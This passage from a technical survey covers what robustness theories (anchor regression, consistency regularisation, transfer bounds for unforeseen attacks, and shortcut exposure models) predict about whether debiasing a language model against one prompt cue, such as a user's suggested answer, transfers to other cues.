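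The guarantee does not cover the last column, because the training regions did not differ in wealth. The ranking reverses here, and settings that protect more strongly against shifts in schooling have larger errors. A predictor that no longer uses schooling as a sign of wealth misses most of the change when a new region is richer. If the training regions had differed in wealth, M would have included that direction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example where the hidden variable shifts. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has a fairly stable error in that example, while the true causal weight does worse than every alternative.

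It is conjecture that the theorem carries over to prompt cues. If it did, the anchor would record which option the user suggested, and a larger γ would cover a more insistent suggestion, such as "I'm absolutely certain it's B". A larger γ would cover a mislabelled example only if that example moved the model's features along the same line.

### Large shifts in a few environments

The limit on each direction depends on an average over the training data, so a large shift that occurs in only a few environments barely raises it. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of the data come from environments with shifts of size 1 along one direction, and 10% from environments with shifts of size 3 along another. The average squared shift is 0.9 in both directions, so covering the rare shifts requires a γ of at least 10. Such a γ also protects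 against shifts of size 3 in the first direction, where no shift was larger than 1, and makes predictions worse on the common environments.

Londschien's method replaces the average squared mean error with its average over the worst fraction α of environments. With α at 0.1, a γ of 1 covers the rare shifts. Londschien tested it on New York taxi fares, training on about six million trips from July 2019 and testing on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of pickup zones and left the average error about the same. This held for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network, although the theorem covers only the linear model.

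For debiasing, this suggests that a model can be protected against a cue that is uncommon in the training data, provided the objective gives enough weight to the cases where the cue appears. But when α is small, the covered set consists of blends of the training shifts and their opposites, scaled by √γ, so it still excludes any direction in which the training data did not vary.

### What happens in a new direction

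Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, worked out the best that any method can do when a test shift has a component outside the training directions. In their model, each environment adds its own shift to the features:

features = shift + noise₁

label = β · features + noise₂

The weights β and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment. The two noise terms may be correlated, and this is the source of spurious correlations. One training environment has no shift and serves as a reference.

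The seen directions are those that combinations of the training shifts can reach, and the unseen directions are perpendicular to all of them. Training data determine β only along the seen directions. Noise contributes equally to the average product of features and label in a shifted environment and in the reference environment, so subtracting one average from the other removes the noise and leaves only the effect of β along the shift. A direction that never shifts adds nothing to this difference, as with the watermark that is equally common on camel pictures in every country.

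Any weights along the unseen directions are consistent with the training data, so the worst case is unlimited unless one assumes some cap on the size of β. Suppose this cap is C, and let U be the largest size that the unseen part of β could then have, so U² = C² − |seen part of β|². Let γ measure the squared size of the test shift in seen directions and γ′ its squared size in new ones. Kostin and colleagues proved that

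worst-case error = error with no shift + γ · (mismatch in seen directions) + γ′ · (U + |b_new|)²

where b_new is the weight the model puts on the new directions. If C is 5 and the seen part of β has size 3, then U is 4. A model that puts no weight on the new direction has a worst-case term of 16γ′. A model with a weight of 1 there has a term of 25γ′, because the true weight might be −4.

When the new shifts are large, the best predictor gives the new directions no weight, but the 16γ′ remains. No algorithm can remove it using the same training data, because the uncertainty is about β itself. When the new shifts are small, ignoring these features would hurt prediction more than it helps, so the best predictor keeps some weight on them.

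Kostin and colleagues compared methods on simulated data with 15 features and seven environments. Six of the environments had random shifts, so there were six seen directions and nine unseen ones. For each set of shifts, the simulation used the true weights that would produce the largest error while still fitting the training data. When the test shifts stayed within the seen directions, the error of anchor regression levelled off as γ rose from 0 to 10, while that of least squares kept rising. They then fixed γ at 40 and added shifts in two unseen directions, raising γ′ from 0 to 2. All errors rose in proportion to γ′. The error of a predictor designed for unseen directions stayed close to the theoretical minimum, while the errors of anchor regression and least squares rose much more steeply.

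They found a similar pattern in measurements of gene activity from single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most closely correlated with it. The training data were 10,691 ordinary cells plus 20 cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. The test data included cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of the other two, in proportions of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. At 0%, the best performers were anchor regression and DRIG, a related method that also uses differences in how widely the features vary. When the test data included any unseen kind of suppression, both did worse than least squares. The predictor designed for unseen directions did better than anchor regression and DRIG, and its lead grew with the proportion of unseen shifts.

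This matters for debiasing because least squares is the counterpart of ordinary training. A method that makes a model more robust to the shifts it trained on can leave it less robust to new shifts than ordinary training would. The theorem and the gene data show that this can happen in linear prediction, but not how often it happens in language models.

### The overlap prediction

Most new biases will probably partly resemble the trained one. A model with two features shows what the linear theory predicts for these cases. Suppose training has removed the error in the model's weights along direction 1 but left an error of 0.5 along direction 2. The test environment shifts the features by 4 units at an angle θ to direction 1. The remaining weight error affects only the part of the shift along direction 2, which is 4 sin θ. This changes the prediction error by 0.5 × 4 sin θ = 2 sin θ, which adds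 a squared error of 4 sin²θ. The added error is 0 at 0 degrees, 1 at 30 degrees and 4 at 90 degrees.

The calculation relies on assumptions that match the model of Kostin and colleagues. The label and the prediction are both linear in the features. The shift adds to the features without changing β or the noise, and it is independent of the noise. If the shift depended on the noise, it could interact with the existing errors, and the added error would not be a simple square.

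To predict transfer from this, we also need the error before debiasing. Suppose the weight along direction 1 was originally wrong by 0.5 as well. The two weight errors may then push the prediction the same way or opposite ways, and the table averages over both cases.

| Angle between the new shift and direction 1 | Added error before debiasing | Added error after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
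| 0° | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 30° | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 60° | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 90° | 4 | 4 | 0% |

The share removed is cos²θ, the squared overlap between the two directions. This gives the overlap prediction that a new bias should shrink more when its direction overlaps more with the directions that the debiasing data varied. If the data varied several directions, the relevant overlap is with their span, the set of all their linear combinations.

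The prediction holds on average but can fail in individual cases. At 30 degrees, the added error before debiasing is 7.5 if the two weight errors reinforce each other and 0.5 if they partly cancel. Debiasing brings the added error to 1 in both cases, so it doubles the error in the second, even though the overlap is large. A reliable test therefore needs many pairs of biases.

Because the overlap is squared, the predicted reduction is small unless two directions are closely aligned. Directions with a cosine of 0.3 are clearly related, but the expected reduction is only 9%. Overlap by chance is also much smaller in a language model than in the simulation. With the simulation's 15 features, a random shift would have on average 6/15, or 40%, of its squared length in the six seen directions. Even a small language model such as Llama-3.1-8B represents each position in a text with 4,096 numbers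 per layer, so a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/4,096 with any one trained direction. If substantial transfer occurs in such a model for the reason this theory gives, the model must represent the two biases in related ways.

### What would count as a direction in a language model

In the linear theory, a direction describes how the inputs to a fixed predictor move. The closest equivalent in a language model is the average change in its activations caused by adding a cue to a prompt. Researchers could measure this change for a user's suggestion and for a mislabelled example, compute how much the two changes overlap, and compare that overlap with how much training against one cue reduced the effect of the other.

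Using the overlap in this way also assumes that a cue moves the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the question, and that the answer depends roughly linearly on that movement. None of the theorems establishes either assumption. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that developers can train nonlinear models with DRIG's objective, but that DRIG's robustness theorem does not extend to those models. In the theory, training changes only the weights on fixed features. Fine-tuning a language model can change the features themselves, so a direction measured beforehand may not have the same role afterwards. Grunenwald and colleagues came closer to the theory by training a linear classifier on a frozen DistilBERT, and a test of the overlap prediction could start from the same design.

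In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a different kind of direction for seven misleading cues in five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each cue, they took the average activations on prompts where the model gave in to the cue and subtracted the average on prompts where it resisted. Both groups of prompts contained the cue, so the direction reflects whether the model followed it, not the shift the cue causes. Subtracting this direction while a model ran restored 7% to 20% of the correct answers that a cue had overturned, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The direction therefore affects the answer, but most of the overturned answers stayed wrong at the strength the researchers used, which they had limited so that the model kept at least 90% of its correct answers.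 Overlap between such directions may describe only part of what two biases have in common.

The overlap was strongest in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and Mistral, and not statistically significant in Llama or OLMo. If these directions are the relevant ones, the linear theory predicts that training against one cue will transfer more widely in Qwen than in Llama. Comparing the two models would be a better test than a result from one model, because both could use the same cues and training.

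The size of an overlap is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers need to compare it with the overlap between random directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. A cosine near zero is therefore expected by default, though some researchers have taken it as evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

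The predicted reduction also depends on how we measure angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a measure that adjusts for how strongly the model's dimensions vary together. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, which predicts a reduction of 50%. If we measure the second coordinate in units a third as large, the directions become (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the predicted reduction falls to 10%. Rescaling cannot change whether a new shift lies entirely within the trained directions, but it can change any partial overlap. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that claims that models represent concepts as directions differ in which representations count as equivalent, so two studies may not be testing the same claim.

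When an intervention on one bias also works on another, a shared direction may not be the reason. *CogBias* (2026) derived directions for several families of cognitive bias in Llama and Qwen models, including biases of judgement and of information processing. Directions from one family worked almost as well on the others, which the paper interprets as a sign that the directions capture meaningful structure. But in a control experiment, directions perpendicular to the learned ones had effects that did not differ significantly from theirs. This result fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that disturbing the activations in almost any direction changed the biased answers.

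## What consistency regularisation guarantees

Consistency regularisation lets developers create differences in the data themselves, whereas invariance learning and anchor regression rely on differences that already exist between data sources. Developers take an input, make a second version that ought to get the same response, and penalise the model when its two responses disagree. Theorists have proved that this works for the changes used in training. Whether it also works for other changes depends on an assumption that is plausible for small changes to an image but hard to justify when the changes involve two different biases.

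### The objective and its three choices

The penalty is the expected disagreement between the model's responses to two versions of an input:

disagreement = E[ D( φ(x), φ(a(x)) ) ]

Here x is a random input, a is a random perturbation such as adding a user's suggestion, φ is the part of the response that must agree, and D is a distance. A model that responds identically to everything has zero disagreement, so the objective needs something to prevent this. Usually that is the ordinary loss on labelled examples:

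minimise: average loss on the original examples + λ · disagreement

BCT instead holds one side of the comparison fixed at the original model's uncued answer.

Developers have to choose the perturbations, the response φ and the distance D. The perturbations matter most for transfer, since they determine which features vary while everything else stays the same. Developers can average the disagreement over the perturbations or search for the perturbation that causes the most disagreement.

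The response φ can be anything from internal activations to the written answer. Requiring agreement does harm when the right answer ought to change. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, give the example of a photograph of two zebras and the question of how many there are. If an editor removes one zebra, a model whose internal features stay the same can no longer count correctly. They therefore penalise differences in the loss instead:

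(√loss on the original − √loss on the perturbed version)²

A penalty on differences in loss trains the model to do equally well on both versions of an input, even when their correct answers differ. The experiment used handwritten 6s and 9s, which turn into each other when rotated by 180 degrees. The training data were upright digits and upside-down digits with the labels swapped, and the test digits were tilted by 45 degrees. The loss penalty was the only method that beat ordinary training, while a penalty on differences in the output did worse as λ grew. The loss penalty might also suit questions like the one about the military draft, where the answer should depend on gender. But it needs a correct label for both versions, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of consistency training.

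The distance D determines which disagreements are penalised most. Four disagreements of size 1 and one of size 4 have the same total, but their squares add up to 4 and 16, so a squared distance penalises a few large disagreements more than many small ones with the same total. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) favours the squared distance, based on tests with image classifiers.

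### Agreement compared with extra training examples

A simpler method is to add the perturbed inputs to the training set with their original labels. This trains the model to give the correct answer for both versions of each input, and the two answers agree only to the extent that it succeeds. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in linear regression, using the same perturbed examples for both.

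Suppose a perturbation changes the features by Δ. Exact agreement then requires weights · Δ = 0. Each independent direction among the Δs removes one weight from the problem, and the data only have to determine the rest. If there are d features, N labelled examples and label noise with variance σ², and the perturbations vary d_aug independent directions, the expected errors beyond the unavoidable noise are

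enforced agreement: (d − d_aug) · σ² / N

added examples: (d − d_aug + d′) · σ² / N, where d′ is between 0 and d_aug

The value of d′ depends on the perturbations. The paper's numerical example has 30 features, 5 of which affect the label, with 50 examples and a noise variance of 1. The perturbation doubles some of the irrelevant features and reverses the sign of others. If it changes all 25 irrelevant features, enforcing agreement gives an error of 5/50 = 0.10, while adding the perturbed examples without enforcing agreement gives an error between 0.10 and 0.60. If it changes only 20, ten weights remain and enforcing agreement gives an error of 10/50 = 0.20.

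The same argument shows which shortcuts the correction removes in a linear model. Suppose one perturbation moves the features by (1, 0, 0) and another by (1, 1, 0). If the model's predictions must stay the same under both, its first two weights must be zero. The model therefore also ignores a shortcut that moves the features by (0, 1, 0), although no perturbation varied that shortcut on its own. The third weight remains unconstrained, and anchor regression has the same limit.

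These formulas assume that the perturbation never changes the right answer, but Yang and colleagues also studied perturbations that do. With the best choice of λ, the extra error of consistency training still shrinks to zero as the labelled data grow, whereas adding wrongly labelled examples leaves a permanent error. By analogy, when a cue is sometimes right, a mild penalty may work better than enforcing full agreement. Developers need some correct labels to find the best λ.

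In practice, a consistency penalty had a modest advantage over added examples. With 10,000 labelled photographs from 100 classes, a neural network reached 70.6% accuracy with the penalty and 69.4% with added examples. The difference was larger with one perturbed copy per photograph (70.1% against 67.9%) than with fifteen (70.3% against 69.3%).

### The worst-case bound

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, bounded the error when someone applies the most damaging allowed perturbation to every input:

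worst-case error ≤ training error + Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ + sampling term

Here f gives the model's probability for each class, and xᵢ′ is the allowed version of xᵢ for which the model gives the correct class its lowest probability. The distance ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The sampling term shrinks as the amount of data grows.

The proof needs several assumptions:

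- Perturbations never change the label, and they keep independent examples independent.
- The model's response to a perturbed example is closer to its response to the original than to its response to any other example. In a test on synthetic data, this held for 0.5% of examples after ordinary training, 15% after training with added examples and 99.9% after consistency training.
- The perturbations that do most damage on the training sample also do most damage in the whole population.
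- When a perturbation changes the predicted class, it also divides the probability of the correct class by at least e, about 2.7. More than 74% of 50,000 examples met this assumption with an ordinarily trained model.

The theorem has two further problems. It sums the disagreement over all training examples, where the proof supports only an average. With 10,000 examples and a disagreement of 0.001 each, the total is 10, which doesn't limit an error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1. The proof also requires the model to give the correct class a probability of at least 1 under every perturbation, which is possible only if the model is already certain and right. Requiring only that this probability never falls below some value p gives the same bound with the disagreement multiplied by 1/p. If p is 0.05, an average disagreement of 0.01 allows 20 percentage points of extra error. The repaired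 bound is valid under the remaining assumptions, but it is weak for inputs where the model may give the correct class a low probability.

The experiments support the penalty more strongly. Wang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by up to 60 degrees and scored how often the model's responses to rotated copies of one digit were each other's nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0.2 to 1. Training on the worst rotation of each digit gave 94.0% worst-case accuracy and a score of 0.64. Adding the consistency penalty raised these to 98.8% and 0.93.

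The experiments also included rotations not used in training. For a set of small colour photographs, training used only clockwise rotations of 0 to 60 degrees.

| Training | 60° clockwise | Upright | 15° anticlockwise | 60° anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.8% | 83.6% | 65.0% | 22.0% |
| Worst rotations, no penalty | 86.3% | 74.7% | 45.7% | 33.8% |
| Worst rotations with penalty | 88.2% | 87.1% | 67.7% | 40.1% |

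At 60 degrees anticlockwise, training on the worst rotations with the penalty raised accuracy by about 18 points over ordinary training, compared with 62 points at the same angle clockwise. The penalty accounted for only about 6 of the 18 points. It mattered more at 15 degrees anticlockwise, where training on the worst rotations lowered accuracy by 19 points without the penalty and raised it by almost 3 with it. The bound predicts none of these anticlockwise results because it covers only the perturbations in the training set. The corresponding prediction for a debiased language model is that agreement is guaranteed only for the cues used in training, and only if the model generalises to new questions with those cues.

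### The cost of strong perturbations

The linear formula counts how many directions the perturbations vary and ignores how strong they are, which might suggest using the strongest ones available. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, show why this can backfire. Their theorem concerns training on perturbed examples, without a penalty for disagreement, and bounds the difference between the error in use and the error on the perturbed training set:

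difference ≤ R · (distribution shift + dependence on the training examples + dependence on the particular perturbations drawn)

R measures how much the loss can vary, and is 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. For a fixed amount of dependence, more training examples shrink the second term and more perturbations per example shrink the third. Neither change shrinks the first term, which is √(2 · KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original data from the perturbed data. This divergence tends to grow with how far the perturbations move an input.

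Suppose, for example, that half the training prompts contain a cue and none of the prompts in use does. The divergence is then log 2, or 0.69, so the first term alone allows a difference of ½ · √(2 · 0.69) = 0.59 in the error rate. If only a tenth of the training prompts contain a cue, it allows 0.23. The actual difference may be far smaller, but the calculation is a reason to keep plenty of ordinary prompts in the training data. Yang and colleagues found that strong perturbations can reduce accuracy. When they applied ten random transformations in sequence to each photograph, accuracy with the consistency penalty fell from 70.7% to 69.0%, below the 69.7% for added examples. They attribute the drop to transformations that changed what the photograph showed.

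### Perturbations that training did not include

The theory closest to transfer comes from research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to make a classifier fail. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) examines when training against one set of attacks protects a model against a larger set.

Let S(x) contain the versions of input x that an attacker may use in training, and let T(x) contain all of those plus some new ones. Write L_S and L_T for the average loss when the attacker picks the worst version from each set. The gap of interest is L_T − L_S, to which the paper adds a separate term for the finite training sample. To bound it, Dai and colleagues define the variation of the model's features h as the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions, averaged over inputs:

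V(h, T) = E[ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, over x₁ and x₂ in T(x) ]

They then prove that

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the model's output, and σ limits how fast the output changes with the features. The proof is short. The worst version in S(x) and the worst version in T(x) both belong to T(x), so their features are at most the variation apart, and their losses can differ by at most ρσ times that distance.

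Developers cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing the new attacks. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that the variation over T is at most some increasing function of the variation over S, for every feature extractor the training could produce. The function must be zero when the variation over S is zero. In the simplest case it is a fixed multiple k:

V(h, T) ≤ k · V(h, S), so L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · k · V(h, S)

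If ρσ is 1, k is 3 and the variation over the training attacks is 0.2, the new attacks can add at most 0.6 to the loss. Developers can halve this limit by halving the variation over the training attacks, even if they don't know what the new attacks are. The method therefore adds V(h, S) to the training objective as a penalty. This penalty compares the two most different versions of an input, unlike the usual consistency penalty.

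In their 2022 experiments with image classifiers, adding the penalty often helped a great deal. Without it, one classifier trained against changes of limited total size classified 0.8% of images correctly when an attacker could also warp them slightly. The penalty raised this to 34.4%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 88.5% to 85.2%. For another classifier, trained against changes limited separately for each pixel, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of all the attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 82.8% to 72.9%.

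Dai and colleagues also estimated the multiples by measuring both variations in 315 saved copies of models trained on one of the attack sets, with and without the penalty, and finding the lowest straight line above all the points. The multiples in the table follow from the losses they predicted for models without the penalty, and include the factor ρσ.

| Trained against | New attack | Multiple | Predicted limit on loss | Measured loss |
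|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | Larger total change | 1.6 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| Total change | Per-pixel change | 23 | 18.52 | 2.65 |
| Total change | Warping | 20 | 16.51 | 12.26 |
| Per-pixel change | Larger per-pixel change | 2.4 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| Per-pixel change | Total change | 1.4 | 7.86 | 0.93 |
| Per-pixel change | Warping | 1.8 | 9.87 | 5.13 |

The multiple is 23 from total to per-pixel changes but 1.4 in the reverse direction, so good transfer from one bias to another would be weak evidence of transfer the other way. Most of the predicted limits are also far too high to be useful. The measured loss in the first row is slightly above the limit, which shows that a multiple fitted to saved models is only an estimate.

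Later tests gave smaller and less uniform gains. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers against one attack and tested them on eleven others. When the training attack limited the total change, the variation penalty improved accuracy on ten of the eleven. When it limited the change to each pixel, the penalty improved accuracy on seven and reduced it on four, by up to 4.2 points. The paper also proves a bound for two attacks when neither one's set of allowed changes contains the other's. Computing the bound requires measuring how far each attack moves the model's outputs, so it cannot certify protection against an attack nobody has seen.

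One finding matters to anyone who corrects biases in sequence. A classifier's accuracy under the original attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5% after further training on warping alone. With a consistency penalty in both training stages, it fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

### The multiple for two different biases

The argument for transfer requires a reason to expect the multiple k to be small. Dai and colleagues proved that k is finite for linear feature extractors when each attack set contains every change up to some size. Enlarging one such set enough makes it contain the other, so training covers every direction the new attacks can use. Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result extends to neural networks.

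Prompt cues do not move the input in every direction. Suppose a linear model's features respond equally to two perpendicular directions. The trained cue moves the input by 1 along direction 1, and a held-out cue moves it by 0.6 along direction 1 and 0.8 along direction 2. Before debiasing, each cue moves the features by 1, so the multiple (the held-out cue's effect divided by the trained cue's) is 1. If training reduces the response along direction 1 to a tenth and leaves direction 2 alone, the trained cue moves the features by 0.1 and the held-out cue moves them by about 0.8, so the multiple rises to about 8. If training completely removes the response to the trained cue, no finite multiple exists. A small multiple before debiasing therefore does not predict transfer, because successful training can increase it.

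The theorem also assumes that the extractor is at most B times as sensitive to one direction as to another. Even with a single trained cue, this would limit the effect of any other change of the same size to B times the effect of that cue. If B is 5 and the trained cue moves the features by 0.1, no other change of that size can move them by more than 0.5. This bound covers every bias, but it also covers changes to the core feature, so it limits the model's response to evidence as well.

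Part of the success with images may have come from making the classifier less sensitive in general. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tried a penalty that used random noise in place of attacks. For the classifier trained against total changes, the noise penalty raised average accuracy across the twelve attacks from 44.3% to 49.2%, about as much as the variation penalty did (48.9%). It also lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 91.1% to 88.3%. Since the noise penalty was unrelated to any of the attacks, it can only have helped by reducing the classifier's general sensitivity.

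General insensitivity to input changes is less promising for prompt cues, because a cue is often a whole sentence, and changing a sentence of the question can change the right answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the vulnerability of language models only for attacks that stay within a limited neighbourhood of the input. The bound does not cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) or prompt injections (instructions planted in text the model reads).

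There are two better reasons to expect a small multiple. First, both cues may act through the same internal signal. Second, the training cues may include one that changes the features in nearly the same way as the new cue. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues prove a tighter bound that replaces the variation over T with the distance from each new version's features to those of the nearest trained version. If a new cue moves the features by 5 units but lands within 0.3 units of where some trained cue moves them, the tighter bound allows an extra loss of 0.3ρσ, whereas the variation bound allows at least 5ρσ. Training on many different cues makes such near matches more likely, which may be part of why varied paraphrases of a user's suggestion gave more transfer than a single phrasing.

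Researchers could test the assumption directly in a language model by saving copies during consistency training and measuring how far the trained cue and a held-out cue each move the features just before the output. If both movements shrink towards zero together, a finite multiple is plausible. If the trained cue's movement approaches zero while the held-out cue's levels off above zero, the theory gives no guarantee. The Llama results, in which new kinds of cue kept most of their influence, look more like the second pattern. But those studies measured answers, and an answer can stay the same while the features move a long way.

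### When the reference answer is wrong

Consistency training without labels can make a model repeat its original answer more reliably, but it cannot correct that answer. If GPT-3.5 kept its original answers whatever the cue, it would still get 37.1% of the questions in the BCT experiments wrong. In the worst-case bound, these mistakes are part of the training error, which is separate from the disagreement.

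The penalty also misses any bias that affects both versions of a prompt equally. Suppose a model prefers the first option in a list, and developers train it to give the same answer with and without a user's suggestion. The preference affects both answers, so it doesn't add to the disagreement that the penalty measures. If the model picks A because A comes first and the user correctly suggests B, the training rewards the model for staying with A. Developers can reduce the problem by using only reference answers they have checked, but this requires the labels that consistency training was meant to avoid.

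## Why removing one shortcut can expose another

Correcting a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase the errors caused by another that the debiasing data never vary. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found this in image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named after the fairground game in which one mole pops up as the player hits another. A recent theory for linear models explains when this happens and rules out positive transfer, which makes it a useful baseline for language models.

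### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The classifier has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) are both shortcuts. Each matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 out of 8,000.

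Some debiasing methods need each training image labelled with the value of a shortcut. Li and colleagues gave these methods labels for one shortcut or for both. The table shows the accuracies their results imply for two of the methods, group DRO and domain-independent training. Group DRO is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. Domain-independent training learns a separate classifier for each value of the labelled shortcut.

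| Method | Shortcut labels | Same mix as training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
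| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |

With background labels, both methods did better than ordinary training on unusual backgrounds and much worse on unusual objects. With object labels, the pattern reversed. The largest effect came from a method that discards training images until all groups are the same size. When it used object labels, the drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds grew from 15.4 points to 60.2 points.

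The last column shows that every method raised accuracy on images where both shortcuts were unusual, even when it used labels for only one of them. A theory of the effect has to explain this improvement as well as the damage.

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, a large collection of natural photographs, but the evidence there is weaker. They discovered that many classifiers treat a watermark as a sign of a carton, because many training pictures of cartons have one. Repainting training images in other styles, which is meant to stop a classifier relying on texture, increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images of cartons, so the increase amounts to three images. Across all classes, the accuracy lost when they added a watermark barely changed, from 25.4 points to 25.9.

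### A linear account of partial coverage

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives the effect from a simple model with two equally common labels. A core feature and several shortcuts each point to the right label with some probability above one half, and all the features are independent given the label. Developers train on data edited to randomise some of the shortcuts and leave everything else alone. The randomised shortcuts are called covered, and the rest uncovered. The edits supply knowledge about which features are irrelevant, which no method can recover from the original data alone.

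The strength of a feature is its salience:

salience = log( probability that it points to the right label ÷ probability that it points to the wrong one )

A shortcut is aligned on an input if it points to the right label, and misaligned if it points to the wrong one. For inputs whose core feature points to the right label, Alavi proves that the trained model is correct exactly when this margin is positive:

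margin = core salience + saliences of aligned uncovered shortcuts − saliences of misaligned uncovered shortcuts

The proof uses the fact that independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. With unlimited data, logistic regression weights each feature by its salience. A randomised shortcut is right half the time, so its salience is log 1 = 0 and the model gives it no weight. Randomising it doesn't change how much evidence the other features provide, so their weights stay the same. Alavi proves the same rule for noiseless data that a linear model fits with the largest possible margin, where salience is the square of the feature's size in the input.

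Suppose the core feature has a salience of 1.0 and two shortcuts have saliences of 1.5 and 1.2. The core feature is then right about 73% of the time, the first shortcut 82% and the second 77%. The table gives the margin for each group of inputs.

| Covered | Both aligned | First misaligned | Second misaligned | Both misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| First | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
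| Second | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On inputs where only the second shortcut is misaligned, the margin before debiasing is 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, so the model is right. Covering the first shortcut removes the 1.5, which leaves 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the model is wrong. Covering the second shortcut as well brings the margin to 1.0, and the model is right again.

In general, covering an aligned shortcut lowers a group's margin by that shortcut's salience, so the group goes from right to wrong if its margin was positive but no larger than that salience. In the worst group, however, every uncovered shortcut is misaligned, so the margin is the core salience minus all the uncovered saliences. Covering another shortcut removes one of the subtracted terms and raises this margin, so worst-group accuracy can never fall. In the example, the lowest margin rises from −1.7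 to −0.2 and then to 1.0.

A rising margin may bring no visible benefit until it passes zero. The model gets one of the four groups wrong when neither shortcut is covered, and two when one is covered. If developers cover only the first shortcut, the second outweighs the core feature on every input, so the model follows the second. Developers who stopped there and tested all four groups equally would conclude that debiasing had made the model worse.

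Full debiasing also lowers accuracy on data like the training data, from about 87% to 73%, because the original model combines three sources of evidence and the fully debiased model uses only the core feature.

Developers don't always have to cover every shortcut. If the core salience were 2.0, covering the first shortcut would leave a worst-case margin of 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the model would classify every group correctly. Alavi proves that the smallest sufficient set consists of the most salient shortcuts, covered in decreasing order of salience until the core outweighs the shortcuts that remain.

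The UrbanCars results are a check on the rule. A method that has fully removed the background shortcut should be equally accurate on images where only the object is unusual and images where both the object and background are. Domain-independent training with background labels scored 67.7% and 69.5% on these groups, and with object labels it scored 58.1% and 58.4% on the corresponding groups. Group DRO's accuracies with background labels were much further apart, at 69.1% and 39.5%, which suggests that it only weakened the shortcut.

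### Exposure without growth

Li and colleagues describe the effect as one shortcut being amplified when another is mitigated. In Alavi's model, the second shortcut is exposed without being amplified. Its weight stays at 1.2 when the first is covered, but the model loses other evidence that had outweighed it.

A test of transfer can therefore give three different results for the same unchanged weight, depending on what the test inputs contain. Suppose the second shortcut is the held-out bias and always points to the wrong answer:

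| First shortcut in the test inputs | Margin before covering it | Margin after | Apparent transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.3 | −0.2 | Negative |
| Absent | −0.2 | −0.2 | None |
| Misaligned | −1.7 | −0.2 | Positive |

Tests of prompt cues usually correspond to the middle row. When Chua and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on mislabelled examples, the prompts contained no user suggestion, so removing the response to suggestions took away no support. If the theory applies to this setting, which is conjecture, it predicts a BRR ratio of 1. The theory explains neither the improvement Chua and colleagues measured nor the cue that gained influence in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

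Counting changed answers can also miss a shortcut. In the original model, misaligning only the second shortcut lowers the margin from 3.7 to 1.3, which doesn't change the answer, so the shortcut looks harmless. After the first shortcut is covered, misaligning the second lowers the margin from 2.2 to −0.2, and the answer changes. The drop is 2.4 in both cases, so measuring the change in log-odds would have revealed the second shortcut in the original model and shown that it never grew.

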